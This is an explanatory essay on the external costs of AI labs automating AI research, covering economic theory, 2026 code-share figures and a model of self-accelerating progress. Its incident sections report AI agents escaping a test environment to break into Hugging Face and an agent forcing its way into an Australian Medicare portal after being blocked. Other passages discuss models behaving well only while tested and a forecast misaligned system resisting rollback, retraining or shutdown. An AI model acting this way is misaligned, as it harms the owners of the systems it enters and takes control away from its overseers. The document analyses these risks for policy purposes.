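# Can AI labs be expected to bear the social costs of automating AI research?

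## What does it mean for a lab to leave part of its costs to others?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. AI labs (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models) now do this on a large scale. A lab that automates its research can expect better models sooner, and it keeps the revenue they bring in. If the faster work goes wrong, some of the harm falls on people with no connection to the lab. Economists call this harm an external cost, and they generally predict that a company will give too little weight to costs that others bear.

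### How much of the work AI does

Much AI research is routine. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a magazine article from 2025, describes people adjusting training settings, running thousands of tests, comparing outputs and looking for ways to get more out of the same hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The labs have published their most striking numbers on building, which includes writing code.

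*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) puts AI's share of new code at 75% or more at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the underlying counts differ. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced its 75% figure in April 2026, referring to new code that AI generated and engineers then approved. The share had been 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, and a little over 25% in 2024. By October Pichai was calling the number "meaningless" because AI influenced every part of the code that Google touched, he said in an interview covered by Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

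As of May 2026, Anthropic can attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to its model Claude. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, calls the 80% conservative because the attribution system has gaps and because some of the remaining lines were produced by other software, not typed by a person. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. For OpenAI, Bodkin and colleagues use a figure of 80% from an interview with its president, Greg Brockman.

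None of this measures research progress directly. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers with AI assistants write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and some of it is worth little.

Anthropic published a measure in September 2026 that comes closer to the research itself. It grades the company's research and development work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according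 to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The 26% is a share of tasks, so it does not mean that Claude made a quarter of Anthropic's discoveries. Anthropic worked it out from Slack messages and other internal records, using an index it describes as a prototype. The word "leads" does not imply that the supervising human followed what happened. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve such work without understanding it, and they regard this as a risk in itself.

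The quantity of machine labour is easier to establish. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Together they work six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August.

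An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) illustrates. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed a person to intervene at least once, and high-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output. AI now does most of the building at these labs, but people still make most of the decisions about what to pursue. At OpenAI, they set the priorities and judge which results are worth following up.

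### What recursive self-improvement means

People usually call this trend recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for quite different things. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it from 2001. He was extending the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

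A research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of the labs, classifies current uses of the term. In all of them, what models can do affects how fast models improve. For the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and for Elon Musk, any such feedback qualifies. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark instead require an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

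Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on the definition. In June 2026, Favaro and Clark wrote on behalf of Anthropic that "we are not there yet". Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. The two statements are compatible because Amodei was using the broad sense. Pichai distinguishes "RSI loops" that already operate inside model development from an "end state" that is still far off.

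Recursive self-improvement here means feedback in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, however much of the work people still do. The stronger claim, that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power, is better called self-sustaining acceleration, a term from Cunningham and colleagues. A lab could hand all of its research to AI and still see progress slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last, which is the gap that Cunningham and colleagues find in Good's argument. In their model, acceleration could also sustain itself while people still do part of the research. How strong the feedback is today is an empirical question, and a lab's agents can harm outsiders whether or not the feedback ever becomes self-sustaining.

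### Private, external and social cost

The Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the classic account of such harms in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the line. What the railway pays for coal, track and crews is its private cost. The burnt timber is an external cost, a harm to people who neither chose the activity nor receive payment for it. Social cost is the sum of the two. A railway that compares its fares with its private cost alone will run more trains than it would if it owned the woods. Its managers need not be callous for this to happen, because the railway's own accounts leave out the burnt timber.

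Internalising an external cost means taking it into account as if it were one's own. A railway might do this out of conscience, because a rule requires spark guards, or because it has to pay for each tree its sparks burn.

A lab's private cost includes salaries, chips, electricity and whatever the lab would lose if its work went wrong. The external cost falls on others, and it can be an ordinary expense. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training because it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. Whatever Hugging Face spent on cleaning up, minus anything OpenAI paid back, is an external cost of OpenAI's research.

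Many losses to other people do not belong in this category. Suppose a lab releases a better model and a rival loses customers to it. The rival did not choose this loss and is not compensated for it. But the first lab earns the money the rival loses, and the customers who switched presumably prefer the new model. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a loss that reaches people only through prices and sales and is matched by a gain elsewhere. Adding the loss to the social cost would ignore that gain. By contrast, when an agent corrupts a hospital's records, the hospital's loss counts as a social cost because it has no matching gain.

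Lost jobs can involve both a transfer and a real waste. Junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical departments has fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025, NDTV reported. If AI is the reason, employers largely save the wages that would-be juniors do not earn, which makes those wages a transfer. The months that a trained programmer spends idle are a real waste. A transfer can also be unjust, and a government may have good reason to compensate the people who lose by it, but that reason is fairness, whether or not there is an external cost.

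### An invented example

Suppose a lab has built a model with the help of its AI agents and must decide whether to spend two months reviewing it before using it to help build the next one. Skipping the review would earn the lab $2 billion but add a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. These figures are invented.

The social cost of skipping is the expected cost of the accident, its probability multiplied by its size, which is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. But the lab is worth $500 billion, and a company cannot lose more than it has. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because no court could make it pay the rest. The lab's own expected loss is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, and the remaining $9.5 billion is external.

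| Invented figures, in $ billion | For the lab | For everyone, the lab included |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the review | 2 | 2 |
| Expected loss from an accident | 0.5 | 10 |
| Net result | +1.5 | −8 |

In expectation, skipping reviews benefits the lab but leaves society worse off, even though the lab in this example knows the exact risk. The lab would skip reviews until the added risk reached 0.4%, where its own expected loss equals $2 billion. Society's break-even point is 0.02%. Between those two probabilities, a lab that looks after its owners would skip reviews that a lab looking after everyone would carry out.

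The table counts the $2 billion as new value, such as a useful service that people get two months earlier. If the lab merely took that money from a rival, society would gain nothing from the haste and would be $10 billion worse off. But if users got far more out of the model than they paid for it, society would gain more than $2 billion, and if the gain were large enough, skipping the review would be the right decision.

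### Pigou's charge and Coase's bargain

Pigou's remedy, now called a Pigouvian tax, is a charge equal to the external cost of one more unit of an activity. In the example, the charge would be $9.5 billion for one skipped review. The lab would carry out the review if it faced this charge on top of its own expected loss of $0.5 billion. A charge of $1.6 billion would also have changed this lab's mind, but a lab that stood to gain $5 billion from skipping would pay it and go ahead, at a net loss to the world. With the charge at $9.5 billion, only a lab with more than $10 billion to gain would skip the review, and on these figures it would be right to. The tax is attractive because the government can set it without knowing anything about any lab's business, though it does need to know the 0.1% and $10 trillion figures.

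Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who may do what, the people involved can trade their way to the better outcome without the tax. Suppose a single owner held everything outside the lab that an accident could damage. If the law allowed the lab to skip its review, the owner would pay up to $9.5 billion to have it done, and the lab would accept anything above $1.5 billion, so they would strike a deal. If the law instead required the owner's permission to skip the review, the lab would offer at most $1.5 billion for it, the owner would refuse, and the review would go ahead. The review happens under either rule, and the rule only determines who pays for it.

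If the single owner is replaced by the world's population, some eight billion people share the $9.5 billion of expected harm, or a little over a dollar each. Nobody would negotiate with an AI lab over a dollar, and few people could find out that a lab had skipped a review. Anyone who did pay would be protecting everyone else for free, so each person does best by waiting for someone else to pay. Paying labs to carry out reviews would also give them a reason to threaten to skip them. Giving everyone a veto wouldn't work either, because one person could block even a project that benefited nearly everybody.

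Some of the people at risk have not been born yet. An accident large enough to cost $10 trillion could leave damage that lasts for generations, and future generations cannot bargain with a lab today. A government can act on their behalf, but it would be setting a rule or a price rather than making a private bargain. Coase himself stressed that real bargaining is costly, and that when it costs too much, the outcome follows the initial legal rule. Here, that means a lab will skip the review if the law allows it to.

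## Which costs and benefits of automated AI research fall on outsiders?

Faster AI research can hurt people outside a lab in several ways besides skipped reviews. Some of these harms have already cost people money, but the largest have only been forecast.

The effects of automating AI research should be measured against slower AI research, not against a world without AI. If automation brings a harm forward from 2030 to 2028, it adds two years of that harm, plus any extra damage caused by people having less time to prepare. Similarly, if it brings a cure forward by two years, it adds two years of the cure's benefits.

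### Agents that broke into other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. The models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. These details come from OpenAI's technical report, as covered in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

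Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected anything suspicious. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it, but its staff had already rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. They also advised users to replace their own access keys, which left a little of the work to people who had nothing to do with OpenAI's test.

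Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it for a full record of what its models had done and for $100 million of computing power, so that developers and researchers could build better defences. By late July OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, according to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026). The computing power would have gone to the field at large, so it would not have repaid Hugging Face for its clean-up.

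Jacobs notes that some security researchers blame human error, because OpenAI may not have isolated the test properly. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the same events as OpenAI effectively losing control of its technology. Hugging Face had the same cleanup to do whichever explanation is right. But the cause affects how hard it is to prevent a repeat, because a lab can fix a test environment more easily than it can train a model not to cheat.

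A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had set it to look up public spending on medicine during an internal evaluation, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent broke in after the portal blocked access to certain information, and it saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

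Most of the expense came after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August but told Australia only on 10 September, by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from papers that a minister tabled in parliament. Nobody at the responsible agency picked up the email until the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Analysts worked overnight to confirm the flaw. The government then set up a taskforce and opened a forensic investigation, and a minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a safer platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

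Australian taxpayers paid for that work, but OpenAI can't fairly be charged for all of it. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the portal was an ageing system that would have needed replacing anyway, and the government's own monitoring had missed the intrusion, a failure that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to examine.

Both break-ins came out of AI research, since a lab has to test a model to develop it. But in both cases the agents were being tested, not doing research for OpenAI. The break-ins are evidence of what agents do with few safeguards and little supervision, and automation gives labs reason to run more agents in those conditions. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At that volume, even a tiny rate of misbehaviour produces many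 incidents, and outsiders will hear about the ones that someone notices.

### The rush to repair old software

The PHP emergency of October 2026 arose instead from the wider use of AI for coding and security. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how two security firms found critical flaws in it, Calif with OpenAI's models and Google's Wiz with in-house ones. The firms warned the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and it began preparing a fix. The details then leaked, so the foundation had to rush the fix out on 21 October.

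The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Volunteers did much of the patching. About 73% of PHP installations were running versions too old for the official fix to cover, so their owners depended on people like Ondřej Surý, a Czech programmer who helped provide updates for those versions. Website visitors also lost access to services. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported that London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, and that Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the site where it publishes its security advice.

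Installing software patches in a hurry carries its own risk, as Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, explained to the news agency AFP in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). Companies used to test a patch at length before installing it, because a working attack took a month or two to appear. Attackers now need hours or days. A company might reasonably accept a 1% chance that an untested patch breaks something if the alternative is an attack that could cost it $50 million. Daniel also points out that website owners had for years not counted the expense of keeping old software, because it seems free until someone attacks it.

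It is hard to say how much of this cost to attribute to the AI labs. The flaws were more than a decade old, and the PHP Foundation had known of the underlying problem for two years. Three weeks after the fix, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts ITPro consulted thought the threat was overblown. In *PHP vulnerabilities*, Lee considers the episode a victory because defenders found the flaws before criminals did. Wiz told him that one of its researchers had done in a week what would have taken a world-class team months.

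Lee is probably right that somebody was going to find the flaws, and that it was better for the finder to be someone who wanted to fix them. But AI shortened the time available for repairs, and automated AI research shortens it further if it brings more capable models sooner. Nearly everyone who uses the web benefits from the repairs, while a few volunteers and overstretched maintainers do much of the work.

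### Research that people can no longer follow

A lab that hands research to AI agents may lose track of how its own models work. The cost falls first on the lab, whose staff will miss mistakes they would once have caught. It also falls on outsiders, who cannot inspect the work themselves and so rely on the lab's employees to notice when something is wrong.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, roughly estimates how much more AI agents could write than people could read. Ten thousand agents, each writing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about ten thousand times more than they could read. Lermen projects a ratio of a million to one by 2030 if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate. Anthropic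 already had 30,000 agents at work in August 2026, but today's ratio is probably lower than the estimate, which assumes very fast hardware and almost no idle time.

Supervisors don't need to read every word. A laboratory director doesn't read every page of every notebook, and Hugging Face's staff did not read all 17,000 recorded actions of the agents that attacked them. They had AI systems analyse the log, and had an account within hours instead of the usual days. That counts somewhat against Lermen's pessimism, but Hugging Face was examining a fixed record after the fact, and it already knew that something had gone wrong. A lab supervising its research has to spot trouble in work that looks fine. Lermen adds that people who watch a competent machine tend to stop checking after the first few good results, a habit that researchers have documented in other kinds of automation.

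The worst outcome in Lermen's account is an alignment failure that nobody can undo. At present, a lab that finds a fault in a model can go back to an earlier version, retrain it or stop. A misaligned system far more capable than people might prevent all three. The harm would fall on everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. This scenario is wholly a forecast. The 2026 break-ins, in which agents got round controls, lend it some support, but Hugging Face evicted its intruders within days.

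### Change that outruns people and institutions

Job losses from AI would reach workers at companies that have never trained a model. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the cost of such a transition rises with its speed. They compare it to the China Shock, the surge of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing towns from around 2000. An occupation that shrinks by 3% a year can do so largely through retirement. If it shrinks by 30% a year, people lose their jobs in mid-career, many of them at once and in the same places, which makes new work harder to find. (Layoffs can also cost other firms their customers, which some economists see as a reason to tax automation.)

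So far this is also mostly a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

There is more evidence about the effects on institutions. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, no Australian law required the company to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that notification was voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a press report in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government now plans a regulator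 that can penalise labs, and is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

A year or so is quick for a new law, but during that year anyone whose systems an agent enters depends on the lab to tell them voluntarily. When AI research speeds up, more happens in the time parliaments take to deliberate.

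Concentration of power is the hardest of these costs to measure. If AI progress began to accelerate itself, a lab with a small technical lead could end up with capabilities far beyond anyone else's. Cunningham and colleagues name Anthropic and the US government as examples of who might hold them. Elites might also use a temporary surge of power to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. If citizens could no longer vote out, sue or bargain with whoever held the lead, that loss would be an external cost. Nobody has observed this cost yet, and it depends on the leader keeping its methods secret.

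### What outsiders gain

Much of the benefit that labs create also goes to others. The most direct evidence comes from online experiments that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) ran to find out how much money people would want in return for giving up AI chatbots. Cunningham and colleagues report that users' consumer surplus in this study, the difference between what the chatbots were worth to them and what they paid, substantially exceeded the firms' revenues.

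A lab that looked only at its revenue would therefore greatly undervalue its products. But the method may overestimate their value, because people usually ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. It also measures the value of chatbots people already use, whereas faster research only gives them a better one some months sooner. Someone who is happy with today's model may not gain much from that.

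Knowledge also spreads beyond the lab that produces it when researchers change jobs or publish papers, and a competitor who learns that a method works can often reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 0.4 percentage points of annual US productivity growth to research and development of all kinds, and argues that most of that value goes to people other than the firms doing the research. Economists have long used such spillovers to justify subsidies for research. In AI, spillovers can also give more people access to a dangerous capability, but they help rivals catch up with a leader, which makes a lasting concentration of power less likely.

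Epoch AI mainly argues that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work across the economy, partly because people get better at producing things by doing it. (This learning is also an argument against taxing compute.) If Epoch AI is right, outsiders' biggest gain from faster AI research might be cheaper goods and services. The survey of executives suggests that outsiders had seen little of this gain by early 2026.

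Lab leaders talk more about medicine. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has suggested that AI could cure all diseases. An earlier cure would be an enormous external benefit, because patients and their families would value it at far more than the drug's price. If a disease kills 500,000 people a year, curing it one year sooner could save up to 500,000 lives.

A year saved in AI research need not bring a cure a year sooner, though. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Models have become much better at reasoning since that exercise, which dates from the time of GPT-4.5, but somebody still has to run the experiments and wait to see how patients in a trial respond. Cunningham and colleagues also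 expect any near-term acceleration to come first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. Because hacking depends on software skill, some of the harms could arrive well before the cures.

Safety research may gain too. A method for catching misaligned models helps every lab that adopts it and everyone those labs might harm, but its inventor earns little from that, so labs have too little reason to look for one. Cheap AI labour lowers the cost of looking. Lermen reports that Anthropic has run thousands of agents in parallel on the safety problem of how a weaker supervisor can reliably oversee a stronger model. Ordinary software can benefit in a similar way. According to Sundararajan, Anthropic announced the day after the PHP fix that it had checked more than 100 open-source libraries by mathematical proof and found bugs that years of testing had missed.

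Lermen doubts that safety research will keep pace. An agent can improve a model's coding by trying changes and checking a score. On one widely used coding test, the best models' scores rose from around 20% to above 85% between 2024 and early 2026. Honesty has no comparable score, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. This objection is strong for agents that need a score to guide them, but weaker when agents check software with proofs, which either hold or do not. A lab could also choose to assign more agents to safety, though it would be paying for a benefit that goes largely to others.

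### Could AI progress still be too slow?

If outsiders gain so much, labs might be moving too slowly for society's good, even while competition makes them reckless. A lab without rivals would probably go too slowly because it would keep only a fraction of the value it created. Competition makes labs move faster and take risks they would otherwise avoid, since a lab that falls slightly behind can lose most of its business. But this may correct only part of the error, so labs could still be moving more slowly than is best for everyone.

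Defenders of this view add that people who run labs would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful. They also point out that slowing AI down has external costs. A politician who restricts chip exports can get credit at home while people everywhere wait longer for the benefits. Similarly, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The neighbours were concerned about noise and electricity bills, and had no reason to consider the value of the computing to strangers.

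The chatbot experiments and the research on spillovers both provide good evidence that labs capture only a little of the benefit, which by itself would make hurrying worth less to them than to society. But a lab that hurries to beat a rival by a month is partly after customers whom the rival would have served almost as well. Those sales are a transfer from the rival, so they can make hurrying worth more to the lab than to society.

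The danger to founders' own lives protects outsiders less than it seems to. Suppose a shortcut adds a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. A founder who stands to make billions might accept that risk to their own life, since people accept comparable risks for much less money. Across eight billion people, it amounts to eight million expected deaths, and almost none of those people own shares in the lab. Fear for their own lives would stop sane founders from taking a 20% risk, but the dispute is over small risks.

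The argument also predicts that labs would press for rules to slow everyone down if they felt trapped in a race that was too fast. Its defenders used to note that labs were not doing this. But Homeland Security Newswire reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for a slowdown in September 2026. Public statements are much easier to make than binding commitments, but these are evidence against the claim that labs are content with the present speed.

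The dispute is mostly about how to weigh a small chance of an irreversible loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that world output is $100 trillion a year and that speeding up AI research brings $2 trillion of benefits but adds some risk of an accident. The speed-up is worth it in expectation if the added probability of an accident is below the benefit divided by the loss.

| What the accident destroys | Loss, in $ trillion | Highest added risk worth taking |
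|---|---|---|
| As much as in the skipped-review example | 10 | 20% |
| One year of world output | 100 | 2% |
| All future world output, discounted at 2% a year | 5,000 | 0.04% |

For accidents from which the world recovers, the case for speed is strong, since few people think that faster research adds a 20% risk of a $10 trillion accident. If the accident is permanent, a risk too small for anyone to measure is enough to reverse the answer. The last row depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar counts for each year it lies in the future. At 5% the loss falls to $2,000 trillion and the acceptable risk rises to 0.1%. Someone who gives future generations the same weight as people alive now would accept far less. (The economist Charles Jones has worked out what it would be worth spending to reduce such risks.)

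Large benefits also raise the threshold. If faster AI research brought forward $100 trillion of benefits, for example by ending most disease, a 2% risk would be acceptable even in the last row. Delay is partly irreversible, because people who die during a year's wait never benefit from the technology, even if the world gets it afterwards. Waiting helps only if researchers use the time to learn how large the risk is or how to reduce it.

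How fast a lab moves and how much danger it creates are often separate choices, though the discussion so far has treated them as one. The two-month review in the earlier example delays every benefit by two months. But OpenAI could have told the Australian government about the Medicare breach in August without slowing any research, and Hugging Face would have been safer if OpenAI had isolated its test properly. A lab can be too slow to bring useful products to the public and still take too little care with its agents.

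## How much does AI speed up AI research?

Several of the harms to outsiders, from mid-career job losses to laws that lag behind, grow with the speed of AI progress. Faster progress also leaves safety researchers less time to find out what is wrong with one model before the next arrives. If a better model makes the lab's own researchers more productive, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the lab gains more by handing further work to AI. Strong feedback of this kind would therefore increase both the harm to outsiders and the lab's private reward.

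### A loop with three links

Cunningham and colleagues model AI research as a loop. Researchers improve algorithms, the methods a lab uses to train its models. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of compute (computing power), and more capable models help with the research. The economists measure an algorithm's efficiency by how little compute it needs to reach a given level of performance. Thanks to better algorithms, training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 now takes about one 700th of the time it took in 2019, when GPT-2 was released.

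The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser raises a grain harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3. Elasticities along a chain multiply, so if 1% more grain produces 0.5% more beef, 1% more fertiliser produces 0.15% more beef.

A trip round the AI loop passes through three elasticities:

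- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. It allows for ideas getting harder to find.
- The response of effort to capability is how much more research a lab gets done, with the same staff and chips, when its models improve.
- The response of capability to algorithms is how much better the models get when the algorithms do.

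AI progress can keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs if

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

If the product is 0.5, an improvement in the models leads, through the extra research it makes possible, to a further improvement half as large, then one a quarter as large, until the effect dies away. The lab's progress would slow down if it stopped adding staff and chips. If the product is 1.2, each improvement leads to a larger one. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

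In most industries that economists have studied, from farming to semiconductors, new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes a growing research effort. AI differs because it can do some of the research that improves it, so the effort might grow by itself.

### Putting numbers into the model

Capability has no natural unit, so the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. One point is a modest step, equal to the gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

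One analysis sets the return to research at 1, meaning that 1% more research effort goes with 1% better algorithms. It bases this on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year. The labs' staff and their compute for experiments had also been roughly tripling every year, so effort and results grew at the same rate.

The economists use 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms, based on a comparison of past models. Training a model with 1% more compute went with about 0.065 more points on the index, so doubling compute went with about 4.5 more points. The economists assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as 1% more compute.

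They have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how large the response must be for the product to exceed 1. It must be greater than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. At that rate, one point leads to algorithms 15% better than they would have been, those algorithms add about one more point, and the cycle repeats.

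The best available comparison comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold increase in productivity. On these figures, the three elasticities multiply to roughly 0.6, so AI progress cannot yet sustain its own acceleration.

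### Why the 9% is shaky

Engineers reported the fourfold gain to their employer, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* agrees, partly because of low-value extra work, which also inflates Anthropic's code counts. In May, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced, because twice as much work need not be worth twice as much. Cunningham and colleagues put the gains those workers reported at 1.4 to 2 times.

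Controlled trials, by contrast, may underestimate the speedup. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, AI tools appeared to slow experienced programmers down. Its second trial left out many of the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most, as well as some of the most enthusiastic AI users. METR (2026) therefore considers the newer estimate a probable lower bound.

Another estimate, by METR researcher Kwa (2026), starts from the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reported. He calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, coding agents must have at least doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. He is making a strong assumption about quality, since Anthropic itself thinks the rise in code overstates the gain in productivity.

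Research uses compute as well as labor, so even a perfect measure of researchers' productivity would not be enough to determine how much AI speeds up research. If engineers can write four times as many experiments but the lab only has the chips to run 1.5 times as many, research has not become four times as productive.

The other two elasticities are uncertain enough to reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, but they cite one estimate of tenfold, which counts every stage of training. At tenfold, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7% a point, which the 9% would exceed. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, because labs have put far more AI labour into research, and that raises the threshold again.

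An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the latest one. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the response of effort to capability is probably still rising. In a note for METR, two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The calculation is more useful for identifying what labs would have to measure than for drawing conclusions about 2026.

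### What could stall the loop

Economists have studied the shortage of compute more closely than any other bottleneck. AI might supply a thousand times as many ideas, but most would be useless if a lab could test no more of them than before. Whether a compute shortage has this effect depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from how four labs changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

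Two versions of the same model give opposite answers about whether labs can substitute compute for research labour. The first measures raw compute and estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that labs can swap the two easily (anything above 1 makes them substitutes). The second measures how many experiments near the size of the largest current models that compute could run. Its estimate is about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The second version is more realistic, since findings from small models do not always carry over to large ones. But it is weak evidence, because it uses 27 data points and assumes that every lab's research compute was a fixed third of its training compute.

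METR has also tested agents on a small research problem, speeding up the training of a language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress flattened out once they had spent a few thousand dollars per attempt. People working on the same problem kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents seem to have run out of easy improvements.

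If AI helps with only part of the work, research may speed up only temporarily. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. The total cost cannot fall below $50 million, however much AI improves that stage. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stop until AI learned to improve the other stage as well.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

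The loop requires models to be good at AI research, but not at everything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Progress could accelerate in coding, mathematics and tuning training runs, where a computer can check the answer, while models improve much more slowly at running a clinic or judging which research question deserves a year's work.

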